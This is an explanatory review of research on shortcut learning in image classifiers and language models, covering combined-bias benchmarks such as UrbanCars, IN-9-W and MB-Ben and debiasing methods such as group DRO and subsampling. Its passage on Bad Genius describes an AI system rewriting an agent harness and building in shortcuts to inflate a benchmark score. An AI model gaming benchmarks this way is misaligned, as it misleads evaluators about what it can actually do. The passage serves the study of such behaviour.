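The nine sets overlap, so their measurements aren't independent. For example, 79% of the question-type set also appears in the key-object set. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot study one shortcut completely free of the others' influence.

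The combined sets are not two-shortcut tests either. The set for question type plus keyword contains answers that are rare for that combination. "Green" might be rare for "what color" and "banana" together but common for "what color" questions overall, so only part of the evidence would be misleading. This may be one reason UpDn scored 55.3% on this set, well above its score on the set for either cue alone.

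ImageNet-W and VQA-VS can be used to detect amplification because they show whether a correction for one cue affects performance on a test for another. They can't show how a model performs when two cues mislead it at once, so they wouldn't have revealed the collapse in accuracy on UrbanCars images where both cues are uncommon.

### Altering the background and watermark together

*MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which also proposes a correction method, alters two cues in the same photograph. It starts with ImageNet-9, which already had a background test, and adds a watermark to the training images as a second shortcut. Each of the nine classes has its own word, such as "Copyright", "Private" or "License". The text varies in size, position and colour, so a network can't find it at a fixed position, as it could in UrbanCars. The training set, IN-9-W, has 45,395 images.

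The cue differs from the one in ImageNet-W because every class has a watermark. The presence of text therefore doesn't identify the class, and the network has to learn which word belongs to which class. Zhao and colleagues describe no training images that carry another class's word. If there are none, the watermark predicts the class perfectly, and the network cannot learn from the training set that the cue sometimes fails.

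They made three test sets of 4,185 images each, all described as variants of Mixed-Rand:

- Rand-B gives the object a random background from a random class.
- Rand-W adds a random watermark belonging to one of the other classes.
- Rand-B+W combines a random background with a random watermark.

With standard training, a large vision transformer was 98.0% accurate on ordinary validation images with their usual watermarks, 77.1% on Rand-B, 73.6% on Rand-W and 74.2% on Rand-B+W. The double test was therefore slightly easier than Rand-W alone, which is very different from the result on UrbanCars.

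This is partly because there are nine classes, so the two misleading cues can point to different wrong classes, which is impossible in UrbanCars. If each cue is equally likely to point to any of the eight wrong classes, both point to the same one in only one image out of eight.

Suppose the object adds 3 to the score of its class, while the background and the watermark each add 2 to theirs. When both cues are misleading, the right class wins by 3 to 2 if they suggest different classes, but loses by 3 to 4 if they suggest the same one. On such images, this classifier would be 87.5% accurate with nine classes and always wrong with two.

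That explains why the two drops need not add up, but not why the double test was easier than Rand-W. If Rand-W kept the original background, replacing it would move 2 points from the right class to a wrong one, so in this example the double test could never be easier.

The difference may be due to chance, since it is only 0.6 points, or about 26 images, and each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The two tests may also be more alike than their names suggest. Zhao and colleagues don't specify, even in their appendix, what each variant leaves unchanged, including whether Rand-W restores the original background or keeps the random one that Mixed-Rand images already have.

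The scores make more sense if all three sets have random backgrounds. Rand-W and Rand-B+W would then be nearly the same test, which would explain their similar results. Pasting the objects onto random backgrounds would lower the score by about 21 points, and misleading watermarks would lower it by another three or four. If Rand-W kept the original backgrounds instead, the watermark alone would lower the score by 24 points, more than the background does, which would be hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the watermark is the weaker shortcut. Until someone confirms which backgrounds Rand-W uses, it is not a safe measure of reliance on the watermark alone.

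### Watermarks on drawings and cartoons

A second set of tests from Zhao and colleagues allows a clearer comparison because two of the tests, IN-R and IN-R+W, differ only in the watermark. The training set, IN-200-W, has 100,000 images in 200 classes, and the watermark for each class is an invented web address made partly of random characters. One test, IN-B, replaces the backgrounds. IN-R consists of the 30,000 renditions in ImageNet-R, and IN-R+W adds a web address from another class to the same images.

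A model with standard training was 91.2% accurate on ordinary validation images, 62.1% on IN-B, 38.8% on IN-R and 38.2% on IN-R+W. Adding the misleading watermark therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Some of that drop may have come from the watermark covering image detail, so the model seems to have relied very little on the web addresses.

The model may never have learned to read the watermarked web addresses. Random characters in varying sizes and colours are hard to make out, and a planted cue is only a shortcut if the model can use it, as the experiments with position in Biased MNIST showed. Adding the correct web address to each rendition would help check this. If accuracy didn't rise, the watermark would be of little use for testing whether a method can remove two shortcuts.

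IN-R+W also combines two kinds of change. A misleading watermark is evidence for a particular wrong class, while turning a photograph into a cartoon mostly removes familiar evidence without favouring any wrong class. The set therefore tests whether a model can ignore a false cue when the object is already hard to recognise. In contrast, the hardest groups in UrbanCars contain two false cues.

### "Strong" and "weak" shortcuts

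Zhao and colleagues also varied the training data to find out which cue mattered more. They trained models on five versions of ImageNet-9: objects alone, objects with backgrounds, objects with watermarks, objects with both, and objects with backgrounds and two watermarks (a copyright word and a web address). They tested each model on Rand-B, Rand-W and Rand-B+W.

Training on objects alone gave the best results overall, and training with backgrounds gave the worst. Training with watermarks came in between, so the background is considered a strong shortcut and the watermark a weak one. When the training images had both cues, results were between those for each cue alone, even with the second watermark.

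Adding a watermark to images with backgrounds improved the results, which is surprising because it gave the model another shortcut to learn. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model came to rely partly on the watermark instead of the background, or that it learned the association between the two as a third shortcut. The first explanation fits the idea that cues compete during training.

A simpler explanation may be that the watermarks in the test images disrupt a model trained without them because they are unfamiliar, while a model trained with them has at least learned to recognise objects with text printed over them. Training on images with backgrounds and randomly assigned watermarks could separate these explanations, because the text would then be familiar but would not help predict the class.

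"Strong" and "weak" describe how a particular model used particular cues. A watermark that is larger, easier to read or always in the same place might well be a strong shortcut. The labels also depend on the tests, which all appear to involve unfamiliar backgrounds in some form. This puts the models trained with natural backgrounds at a particular disadvantage.

### What else changes along with the cue

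Editing a natural image rarely changes only the intended cue. For example, the drop in accuracy from ordinary validation images to Rand-B combines the effect of a misleading background with the effects of cutting out the object and pasting it elsewhere. With ImageNet-9, a tester can separate these effects by using Mixed-Same images as the baseline. Measured this way, the background gap for ResNet-50 was 5.5 points. The 21-point drop on Rand-B isn't directly comparable because it comes from a different network and training set, but some of that drop is probably due to the editing.

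Changes of style are harder to control. Repainting a photograph changes its colours and background as well as the object's texture, and a cartoonist may also exaggerate the object's shape. A drop in accuracy on such images therefore can't be attributed to texture alone.

Editing a test or training set to vary one cue can also leave another cue just as useful as before, or make it more prominent. Li and colleagues found that style transfer, the technique used to repaint the images, often preserved the characters on carton images and sometimes made them stand out more. Replacing the background also left the characters intact, because they lie over the box.

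A cleaner test would use four versions of each object, with both cues common, only the background uncommon, only the watermark uncommon, and both uncommon. Pasting all four in the same way, with watermarks of the same size in the same place, would make any damage from the editing similar in every version, so differences in score would mostly reflect the cues. With more than two classes, the tester should also record which wrong class each cue is associated with and report separate scores for images where those classes match and where they differ. On IN-9-W, the images where they match are the closest equivalent to the hardest groups in UrbanCars, but a single average for Rand-B+W mixes them with many more images where they differ.

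## How are several biases combined in tests of language models, and how do the models score?

Much of the research on shortcuts in language models uses a task called natural language inference. A model takes two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies how they are related. For example, the premise "Maria bought a red bicycle" entails "Maria bought a bicycle", because the second must be true if the first is. The same premise contradicts "Maria has never bought a bicycle" and is neutral towards "Maria cycles to work". The core feature is the relation between the meanings of the two texts.

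The best-known shortcut in this task is word overlap. In the usual training data, a hypothesis that reuses most of the premise's words generally follows from it, so a model can learn to answer "entailment" whenever the words match. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS to detect this shortcut. Every HANS hypothesis reuses words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow. In an invented example of the same style, the premise "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" does not entail the hypothesis "The lawyer thanked the judge".

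Later tests covered more cues, but usually one at a time. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted seven kinds of shortcut in reviews and other short texts, and trained a separate model on each. In one experiment, they added the word "honestly" to every text labelled "excitement" and to none labelled "neutral". BERT, a small language model, was 91.4% accurate on test texts with the same pattern and 20.3% accurate on texts with the pattern reversed.

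Zhou and colleagues knew which label each cue favoured because they had planted the cue and trained BERT on it. Large language models are already trained on text that testers can't control, so testers have to find out by experiment which answer a cue favours (the bias's polarity).

### Finding five biases with the same polarity

Sun, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, used polarity to build MB-Ben, a benchmark whose examples each contain several biases. For most of the cues they considered, they sampled 3,000 examples with that cue from MNLI, a large collection of premise-hypothesis pairs. Each sample had equal numbers of the three labels, so they expected a model unaffected by the cue to give each answer a third of the time. If a model gave one answer much more often, they treated that answer as the cue's polarity.

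The table shows what percentage of the time GPT-5.1 gave each answer for the five cues Sun and colleagues chose. Two texts count as semantically similar if their BERTScore, which measures how closely their words match in meaning, is above 0.88. For the occupation cue, the premise mentions a person in a mostly male occupation and the hypothesis mentions a man. Sun and colleagues constructed these pairs because they couldn't easily find them in existing data.

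| Cue | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis more than five words shorter | 39.4 | 25.2 | 35.4 |
| Speculative word, such as "might" | 39.5 | 25.8 | 34.7 |
| Word overlap above 0.8 | 43.1 | 21.4 | 35.4 |
| High semantic similarity | 40.7 | 24.0 | 35.2 |
| Man and a mostly male occupation | 58.9 | 6.3 | 34.8 |

All five cues make the model answer "entailment" more often, though the occupation cue has a far stronger effect than the others. The extra "entailment" answers replace only "neutral" ones.

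The paper gives no answer counts for balanced examples without the cues, which makes the comparison with one-third less reliable. If GPT-5.1 generally tends to avoid "neutral", part of each imbalance would appear even without the cues. It doesn't avoid "neutral" everywhere, though, since it gave that answer 44.0% of the time when semantic similarity was low.

### Building an example

Existing data contain few examples in which all five cues are present and "entailment" is wrong, so Sun and colleagues generated more from templates. They filled the templates from lists of 30 unisex names, 87 mostly male occupations, six speculative words and 200 pairs of verb phrases written with GPT-4o. The first phrase entails the second in 100 pairs and contradicts it in the other 100. Three of the researchers checked every pair by hand.

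In one finished example, the premise describes Alex, who is "recognized as a constable" and patrols the entire city every day to document its architecture and road layouts. The hypothesis is "He probably patrols the entire city to document notable architectural features." The correct answer is "neutral", because a constable called Alex may be a woman.

The example contains all five cues. "Constable" and "he" are the occupation cue, and "probably" is the speculative word. The premise has 19 words and the hypothesis 11, a difference of eight. Nine of the hypothesis's 11 words also occur in the premise, an overlap of 82%. A program checked the cues in each generated example and kept only the examples that met the requirements, including the BERTScore threshold.

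To make a matching example whose correct answer is "entailment", the template splits the premise into two parts, saying first that Alex is recognised as a constable and then that "He" patrols the city. The pronoun shows that Alex is male. The neutral examples use the same verb phrases, so the correct answer depends only on whether "He" appears.

MB-Ben has two sets of 6,000 examples with balanced labels. One has all five cues in every example, and the other has a random three of the five. All the cues favour "entailment", so they help on a third of the examples and mislead on the rest. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 33.3%.

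The 6,000 examples are not fully independent. If a model's answer depends mostly on the verb phrases, they are closer to 200 separate questions, and the standard error of a score near 56% would be about 3.5 points instead of 0.6. Comparisons between models on the same questions would be more precise than that.

### Scores with three and five biases

Sun and colleagues tested four large models with and without extended reasoning, where they work through intermediate steps before answering. The first two columns of figures show the models' accuracy in per cent. The last column is a calculation explained below.

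| Model | Three biases | Five biases | Five biases, if one bias caused every error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59.1 | 53.2 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 71.4 | 53.8 | 52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 | 54.7 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 81.7 | 56.2 | 70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 55.8 | 51 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning | 87.9 | 57.1 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9 | 61.1 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning | 82.3 | 63.4 | 71 |

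The paper concludes that reasoning brings only a small improvement, which isn't worth the extra computing time. This fits the results with five biases, where reasoning added 0.6 to 2.3 points, but with three it cut GPT-5.1's error rate from 29.3% to 12.1%. It also added 4.2 points for Gemini and 0.4 for Claude. For Qwen3 it added either 12.3 or 2.8 points, depending on which of the paper's two scores without reasoning is used, 59.1% in one table or 68.6% in another.

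Sun and colleagues also tried four methods for correcting biases without retraining the model. Domain-context calibration gives the model random words from the test data, measures which answer it tends to give by default, and corrects for that tendency. Batch calibration estimates the tendency from the model's average scores on real examples. UniBias finds and removes internal components that bias the model towards particular answers. Causal-guided active learning finds examples on which the model is biased, derives descriptions of the biases from them, and uses the examples and descriptions to steer the model.

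With five biases and no worked examples in the prompt, the best method raised Qwen3 from 53.2% to 54.8%, Gemma 3 27B from 46.7% to 52.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 34.2% to 41.9%. Llama had the most room to improve because it started barely above the score of a model that always answers "entailment". Putting three ordinary MNLI examples in the prompt raised Gemma to 59.6%, more than any of the four methods did, and none of them improved on that score.

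Calibration mainly changes how readily a model gives each answer, which can limit how much it helps even though all five biases favour the same answer. If the model's scores for a neutral example and its entailment counterpart are almost the same, making "entailment" less likely will correct the neutral example but make the model wrong on its counterpart. The scores may be this close because such pairs differ only by a single "He".

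GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and there seem to be no published MB-Ben scores for models newer than Claude Opus 4.7. Current models may do considerably better.

### Do the biases add up?

Sun and colleagues interpret the falling scores as the combined effect of more biases. They use HANS as the test with one bias. The next table shows accuracy in per cent for the three models they tested on all three sets, without reasoning or worked examples in the prompt.

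| Model | HANS | Three biases | Five biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 76.2 | 68.6 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7 | 71.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5 | 49.6 | 34.2 |

HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", in equal numbers. A model that always answered "entailment" would therefore score 50% on HANS but 33.3% on MB-Ben, even though it was no more biased. To correct for this, the scores can be rescaled so that always answering "entailment" gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 100. Gemma then rises from 47 on HANS to 58 with three biases, Qwen3 barely changes (from 52 to 53) and Llama falls from 31 to 24. If Qwen3's other published score is used, Qwen3 falls to 39 instead. All three models still do much worse with five biases, where Gemma scores 30, Qwen3 20 and Llama 1.

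The sentences also differ. HANS tests grammatical constructions, such as the passive in the example about the lawyer, while MB-Ben's examples are longer and involve speculation and missing information about gender. HANS may not isolate one bias either, because sentences made of the same words are often semantically similar too. A fair comparison would use MB-Ben's own sentences with one cue at a time, which Sun and colleagues didn't test.

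The comparison between three and five biases is better because both sets were built the same way, but accuracy could fall even if the biases' effects don't add up. If Sun and colleagues chose the three biases evenly, each of the five appears in 60% of the three-bias examples and all of the five-bias examples. If one strong bias caused every error and the other four had no effect, the error rate would be 1 / 0.6, or 1.67, times as high with five biases. For Claude without reasoning, it would rise from 18.1% to 30.2%, giving an accuracy of 70%, as the last column of the earlier table shows.

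This explanation is sufficient for GPT-5.1 without reasoning, which did slightly better with five biases than the calculation predicts. It accounts for a little over half of Claude's fall in accuracy without reasoning and about two thirds of Gemini's. It largely fails for GPT-5.1 with reasoning, whose accuracy should have fallen only to 80% but fell to 57.1%. This last result supports the authors' interpretation, because something about the five-bias examples, beyond the greater frequency of any one cue, made them much harder for this model.

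The occupation cue is the obvious candidate for a single strong bias. When Sun and colleagues tested it separately, GPT-5.1 answered "neutral" only 6.3% of the time, although a third of the examples were neutral, so it must have been wrong on at least 27% of all the examples. On MB-Ben with five biases, its error rate without reasoning was 44.2%, so an effect of the same size would account for about three fifths of its errors. In an earlier version of the paper, Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o also rarely answered "neutral", doing so on 11.5% of such examples.

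### Can "he" refer to Alex?

MB-Ben's neutral examples depend on a strict reading of the pronoun. Alex is the only person mentioned, so many readers would take "he" to mean Alex and conclude that the hypothesis follows. A model that read the sentences this way and made no other mistakes would get every neutral example wrong and score 66.7%. Every score with five biases is lower, including Claude's 63.4%.

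This would also help explain why reasoning makes so little difference with five biases. A model can think carefully about the example and still decide that "he" is Alex, because the disagreement is about how to read the sentence. A simple test would be to tell the model not to infer anyone's gender from a pronoun.

The pronoun can't explain all of the results. Most scores with five biases are several points below 66.7%, so the models must also get other examples wrong. Sun and colleagues report higher error rates on contradictions than on entailments, as expected if the cues favour "entailment". With reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 87.9% on the set with three biases, so it must have answered at least 64% of the neutral examples correctly. The paper doesn't explain how neutral examples were made when the occupation cue was absent, so the pronoun may have mattered less in that set.

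GPT-5.1 also shows some evidence of a real occupational stereotype. When the hypothesis was about a man, it answered "entailment" 36.0% of the time for mostly female occupations and 58.9% for mostly male ones. It answered "contradiction" 57.7% and 34.8% of the time, respectively. A fixed reading of who the man is wouldn't produce this difference. However, in the paper's example for female occupations, the premise refers to a nanny as "she" and the hypothesis is about a man, yet the pair is labeled neutral. If other examples share this flaw, the model may have been right to answer "contradiction".

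A smaller problem is that the speculative words can change a sentence's meaning as well as act as cues. One of the six is "must". "He builds furniture" entails "He might build furniture" but not "He must build furniture", if "must" expresses an obligation. Adding "could" to a hypothesis that contradicts the premise may also make the two compatible. The researchers checked the pairs of verb phrases in the templates, but the paper doesn't mention checking every pair with every speculative word.

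### Biases that push in different directions

Sun and colleagues also made a set with two biases of opposite polarity. High semantic similarity favours "entailment", while word overlap below 0.2 favours "neutral". They selected 6,000 examples with both cues from SNLI, another collection of premise-hypothesis pairs, and compared them with two sets of the same size, each with only one of the cues. Because these examples already existed, the test avoids the problems with MB-Ben's templates.

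Gemma was 71.5% accurate with low overlap alone, 73.6% with high similarity alone and 74.3% with both. Llama scored 61.2%, 64.9% and 65.3%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two biases partly cancel out.

Cancellation is plausible because the two cues can favour different wrong answers, as they do on a contradiction and could in the image tests with nine classes. But the evidence is weak, because the advantage over the better single-bias set is only 0.7 points for Gemma and 0.4 for Llama, and the standard error of each difference is about 0.8 points. The sets also contain different sentences, so the pairs with both cues may be easier. Sun and colleagues could test for cancellation more directly by counting the answers, as they did to measure polarity. If the biases cancel, the shares of "entailment" and "neutral" should both move back towards a third.

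### Placebo changes

MB-Ben's examples differ from ordinary text in many ways besides the five cues, so an error may be due to the unusual wording rather than the cues. A placebo, a change to the same example that leaves the cues alone and shouldn't affect the answer, helps separate the two explanations. If a placebo lowers accuracy as much as adding a cue does, the cue's polarity probably isn't the cause.

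*Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) included placebos in Syn-Ledger, a benchmark for AI agents. The paper studies the harness, the software that controls a language model's instructions, memory and use of tools. Another AI system can rewrite the harness to raise a benchmark score, and may build in a shortcut as it does so.

Each of Syn-Ledger's 320 tasks requires a calculation from figures in two of twelve documents. Five cues help identify the two useful documents: a short filename, a shallow folder, a high position in the search results, relevant records near the start of the document and a particular table format. In the standard version, for each cue, seven eighths of the useful documents have the favourable value, compared with half of the others. In the balanced version, no cue or combination of cues predicts which documents are useful. Zhu and colleagues can also balance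 any one cue and leave the other four unchanged, which isn't possible with MB-Ben.

The five placebos change the line endings, the order of the metadata, the spaces at the ends of lines, the order of low-ranked irrelevant documents, and the section labels. Zhu and colleagues used them only to audit the benchmark, by recomputing every answer after each change and confirming that it stayed the same. They didn't report how the changes affected an agent's score, which would have been the more informative control for measuring shortcuts.

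Such a control would be useful because accuracy fell from 81.9% on the standard version to 15.2% on the balanced one with the original harness, which nobody had optimised for the benchmark. Some of that fall may not come from a preference for the cues. The agent can open files only six times per task and sees half a document each time, so it needs an extra opening to reach a record that has been moved to the second half. A useful placebo would have to make the documents equally difficult to search without changing how well the cues predict the right ones. Adding spaces at the end of a line is much too small a change to do this.

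Zhu and colleagues control for difficulty in another way, by measuring how much each new harness improves on the original in both versions. The HarnessEvolve method gained 11.7 points on the standard version but only 3.0 on the balanced one. Their own method, CHASE, searches for changes in presentation that reduce a harness's gain, and limits how much of the gain later harnesses may lose under those changes. CHASE gained 5.3 points on the standard version and 23.1 on the balanced one. Subtracting the original score removes any difficulty that affects both harnesses equally, but it doesn't measure how much the original harness already depended on the cues.

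The opposite control keeps the cues and removes the core feature. *ABCD*, a study of multiple-choice tests, does this by making questions and answers out of random words and arbitrarily marking one answer correct. Guessing would give 25%, but several of the thirteen models tested scored above 95% by using patterns in the test's format. This shows that the cues are enough for a high score, but not how much a model would use them if the questions made sense.

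Placebos for MB-Ben would be easy to write. A tester could replace "probably" with an adverb that expresses no doubt, or "constable" with an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, and leave the rest of the example unchanged. If the model still answered "entailment" when Alex had a gender-balanced occupation, the pronoun would explain the answer better than the stereotype.

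## Why does correcting for one known shortcut increase reliance on another?

A training method that uses labels for one shortcut can make that shortcut useless for predicting the class. A second, unlabeled shortcut stays as useful as before, and the model may come to depend on it more. Li and colleagues looked for this effect in UrbanCars, a dataset where the background and a smaller object both usually match the type of car. They trained models with four methods, using labels for the background, the object or both.

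### Four methods that use shortcut labels

Group DRO (gDRO) minimises the error of the worst group. Its objective is

min over *θ* of max over groups *g* of *L*(*g*, *θ*)

where *θ* stands for the network's weights and *L*(*g*, *θ*) is the average loss on the training examples in group *g*. Sagawa and colleagues solve this by giving each group a weight of its own. At each step, the algorithm takes an example, increases the weight of its group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one. It then updates the network in proportion to the group's weight, so groups with high losses have more influence.

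gDRO depends on the network still making errors in training. If the network has memorised every image, the loss is close to zero in every group, and the worst group's loss is no longer clearly higher than the others. On the celebrity faces, gDRO and standard training both reached only 41.1% worst-group accuracy with the usual settings. Stopping early raised gDRO to 88.3% but lowered standard training to 25.0%.

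Domain-independent training (DI), which *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019) tested against several alternatives, uses one set of learned features but a separate final classifier for each value of the shortcut. With background labels, one classifier learns only from cars on urban backgrounds and the other only from cars on country ones. At test time, the network adds up the scores *s* from both classifiers:

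predicted class = the *y* with the highest value of *s*(*y*, urban) + *s*(*y*, country)

Each of the two classifiers trains on images with only one type of background, so it cannot use background type to tell them apart. On small photographs where the shortcut was whether the image was in colour or greyscale, DI raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.0%.

Subsampling (SUBG) discards random examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that SUBG was almost as good as gDRO on four standard benchmarks. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8%, compared with 80.5% for gDRO.

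Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network in the standard way, then replaces its last layer with one trained on balanced data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* after finding that networks often learn the core feature but give it too little weight. A network trained on Waterbirds had 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images, but 93.7% when the same birds were on a plain grey background. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on medical images and concluded that it could improve worst-group accuracy but remained susceptible to shortcuts.

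### What happens to the other cue

In each UrbanCars class, 200 of the 4,000 training images have an uncommon background and 200 have an uncommon object. Ten images have both. To balance the backgrounds, SUBG keeps the 200 images with an uncommon background and a random 200 of the other 3,800.

| Images per class | Full training set | Backgrounds balanced | All eight groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
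| Total | 4,000 | 400 | 40 |
| Uncommon background | 200 (5%) | 200 (50%) | 20 (50%) |
| Uncommon object | 200 (5%) | about 20 (5%) | 20 (50%) |

After this step, the background no longer predicts the car, but the object still matches the car 95% of the time. SUBG has also discarded nine tenths of the images in which the object doesn't match the car, and nine tenths of the images from which the network could learn what trucks look like. With labels for both cues, SUBG can stop the object from predicting the car too, but this leaves only 80 images.

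gDRO and DI keep all 8,000 images, but background labels alone leave the object just as informative for them. In each of the four groups that gDRO compares, the object matches the car in about 95% of images, so a classifier could do well in all of them using only the object, like the earlier bird classifier that used only signatures.

These counts explain why the second shortcut survives, but not why reliance on it should grow. One possible reason is that the object can remove more error when the background is useless. By the earlier cross-entropy figures, it can remove more than four times as much as when the classifier already uses the background. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also found that networks learn a shortcut more easily when it correlates more strongly with the label, and after balancing, the object is the only planted shortcut that still correlates strongly.

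However, balancing also leaves more error that learning the car's shape could remove. Alavi's simple model weights each cue by the logarithm of its odds, so the object's weight would be log 19 both before and after the correction. Greater reliance must therefore come from something the model leaves out, such as competition between cues during training, or too few images to learn the core feature well. Li and colleagues left a theoretical analysis to future work.

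### Reweighting instead of discarding

Another way to balance the backgrounds is to keep every image and weight those with an uncommon background 19 times as heavily as the rest. This gives the same weighted proportions as SUBG, so the object still matches the car 95% of the time.

Unlike SUBG, reweighting keeps all 200 images per class that contradict the object, but the ten images with both cues uncommon carry half of the total weight of those 200. By a standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², the 200 images are equivalent to only 38 equally weighted ones, compared with the 20 that SUBG keeps.

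A few heavily weighted images are also easy to memorise. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, a network trained on repeated copies of the rare images was 89.1% accurate when the copies were randomly cropped and flipped, and 79.2% accurate when they were not. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar weakness in a toy problem with one core feature, one shortcut and 1,200 noise features. Reweighting and subsampling both solved it, but with reweighting, worst-group accuracy declined as training continued, so it mattered when training stopped. Subsampling can therefore be useful even though it discards data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data helps a simple linear classifier when the data are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

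gDRO differs from fixed reweighting because its weights depend on the current losses rather than the sizes of the groups. This made a large difference on MNLI, where Sagawa and colleagues treated negation words such as "never" as a shortcut for "contradiction". Worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with standard training, 64.8% with fixed weights and 77.7% with gDRO. The fixed weights seem to have overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of others.

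Selecting training data to weaken a correlation doesn't guarantee a robust model either. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, studied methods for choosing small training subsets from ten datasets, including three versions of UrbanCars. Some methods reduced the correlation between shortcut and label by favouring difficult examples, but this did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy.

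### Results with labels for one cue

The table gives the scores Li and colleagues reported, in per cent or percentage points. A negative gap means accuracy was higher than in-distribution accuracy. Standard training doesn't use shortcut labels, but the researchers used the labels for the named cue to decide when to stop each run. The last column is a calculation explained below.

| Method | Cue with labels | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Average effect of the other cue |
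|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Background | 97.8 | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 | 33 |
| gDRO | Background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 | 40 |
| DI | Background | 94.7 | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 | 28 |
| SUBG | Background | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 38 |
| DFR | Background | 97.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 | 32 |
| Standard | Object | 97.6 | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 | 37 |
| gDRO | Object | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 | 44 |
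| DI | Object | 94.2 | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 | 38 |
| SUBG | Object | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 | 64 |
| DFR | Object | 97.4 | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 | 39 |

All eight corrections reduced the gap for the labelled cue and increased the gap for the other. SUBG had the largest increases. With background labels, the object gap rose from 11.3 to 36.4 points, and with object labels, the background gap rose from 15.4 to 60.2.

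Yet the joint gap shrank in all eight cases. With background labels, DI raised accuracy on images where both cues were uncommon from 29.3% to 69.5%. Amplification therefore doesn't mean the corrected model is worse overall. With the four combinations of common and uncommon cues weighted equally, average accuracy fell clearly in only one case, from 74% to 64% for SUBG with object labels.

The object gap can grow while the joint gap shrinks, without any change in how much the model relies on the object. The object gap is measured on images with an uncommon object and a common background. Under standard training, the background favours the right answer on these images and offsets the misleading object. A model that ignores the background loses that help, so its object gap can grow.

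In the earlier water-bird example, the bird's shape counted for 1.0 and each cue for 0.8. When only the signature is uncommon, removing the background's contribution lowers the total from 1.0 to 0.2. A little noise could then cause an error, even though the signature still counts for 0.8. When both cues are uncommon, the same correction raises the total from −0.6 to 0.2.

A fairer measure of reliance on the object is how much accuracy falls when the object becomes uncommon, averaged over common and uncommon backgrounds. The last column of the table gives this average when the background has the labels, and the equivalent for the background when the object has them. With object labels, SUBG raised the average drop from 37 to 64 points, so it did increase reliance on the background. gDRO raised the drop by about seven points with either set of labels. The other five corrections changed it by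 about five points or less, and DI with background labels reduced it.

The results are similar on the log-odds scale. SUBG with object labels increased the average effect of the background from about 3.0 to 3.9, and none of the other seven corrections changed the average effect of the unlabelled cue by more than about 0.3. The test set is too small to establish changes of that size. Losing a helpful cue would therefore be enough to produce most of the growth in the published gaps, even if reliance on the remaining cue did not increase.

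That distinction matters less to someone using the model on images where only the object is misleading, because accuracy on those images fell from 86.5% to 56.2% after SUBG with background labels.

### Results with labels for both cues

With labels for both cues, all four methods reduced all three gaps. For comparison, standard training had gaps of 15.3, 11.2 and 69.2 points.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
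|---|---|---|---|---|
| gDRO | 91.6 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DI | 89.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| SUBG | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| DFR | 89.7 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

DI did best, with almost the same accuracy whether the cues were common or not. SUBG's accuracy also varied little, but it was only 71.1% in-distribution. Some loss is unavoidable because a model that ignores the shortcuts can't use them when they are right. But DI ignored them at least as fully and was still 89.0% accurate, so most of SUBG's remaining deficit probably comes from training on 80 images instead of 8,000.

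DFR had a large joint gap even with both sets of labels. One reason may be that Li and colleagues retrained the last layer on a balanced subset of the original training images. Kirichenko and colleagues had found that images held out from the initial training worked significantly better, and used them to reach 92.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The network has already fitted the original training images, so its features may make them look easier to classify than new ones. The balanced subset also contained only 80 images, far fewer than the last layer's input features.

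### When changing the images amplifies another cue

Targeted augmentation alters a cue in the training images so that the cue no longer predicts the class, and it needs no shortcut labels. But the altered images may keep another shortcut intact or make it easier to detect.

Style transfer is the main example. It removes texture but can make the watermark on carton images more prominent. The repainted image keeps the label "carton", so the watermark still predicts the label well after texture has become a poor predictor. Replacing the background also leaves the watermark intact.

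Li and colleagues tested both augmentations by retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on a mixture of original and altered images. Style transfer reduced the fall in accuracy on stylised images from 69.4 to 64.0 points but raised the carton gap from 30 to 36 points. Background replacement reduced the background gap from 5.2 to 4.7 points and raised the carton gap to 36. These increases fit the explanation, but each amounts to only three more carton images out of 50.

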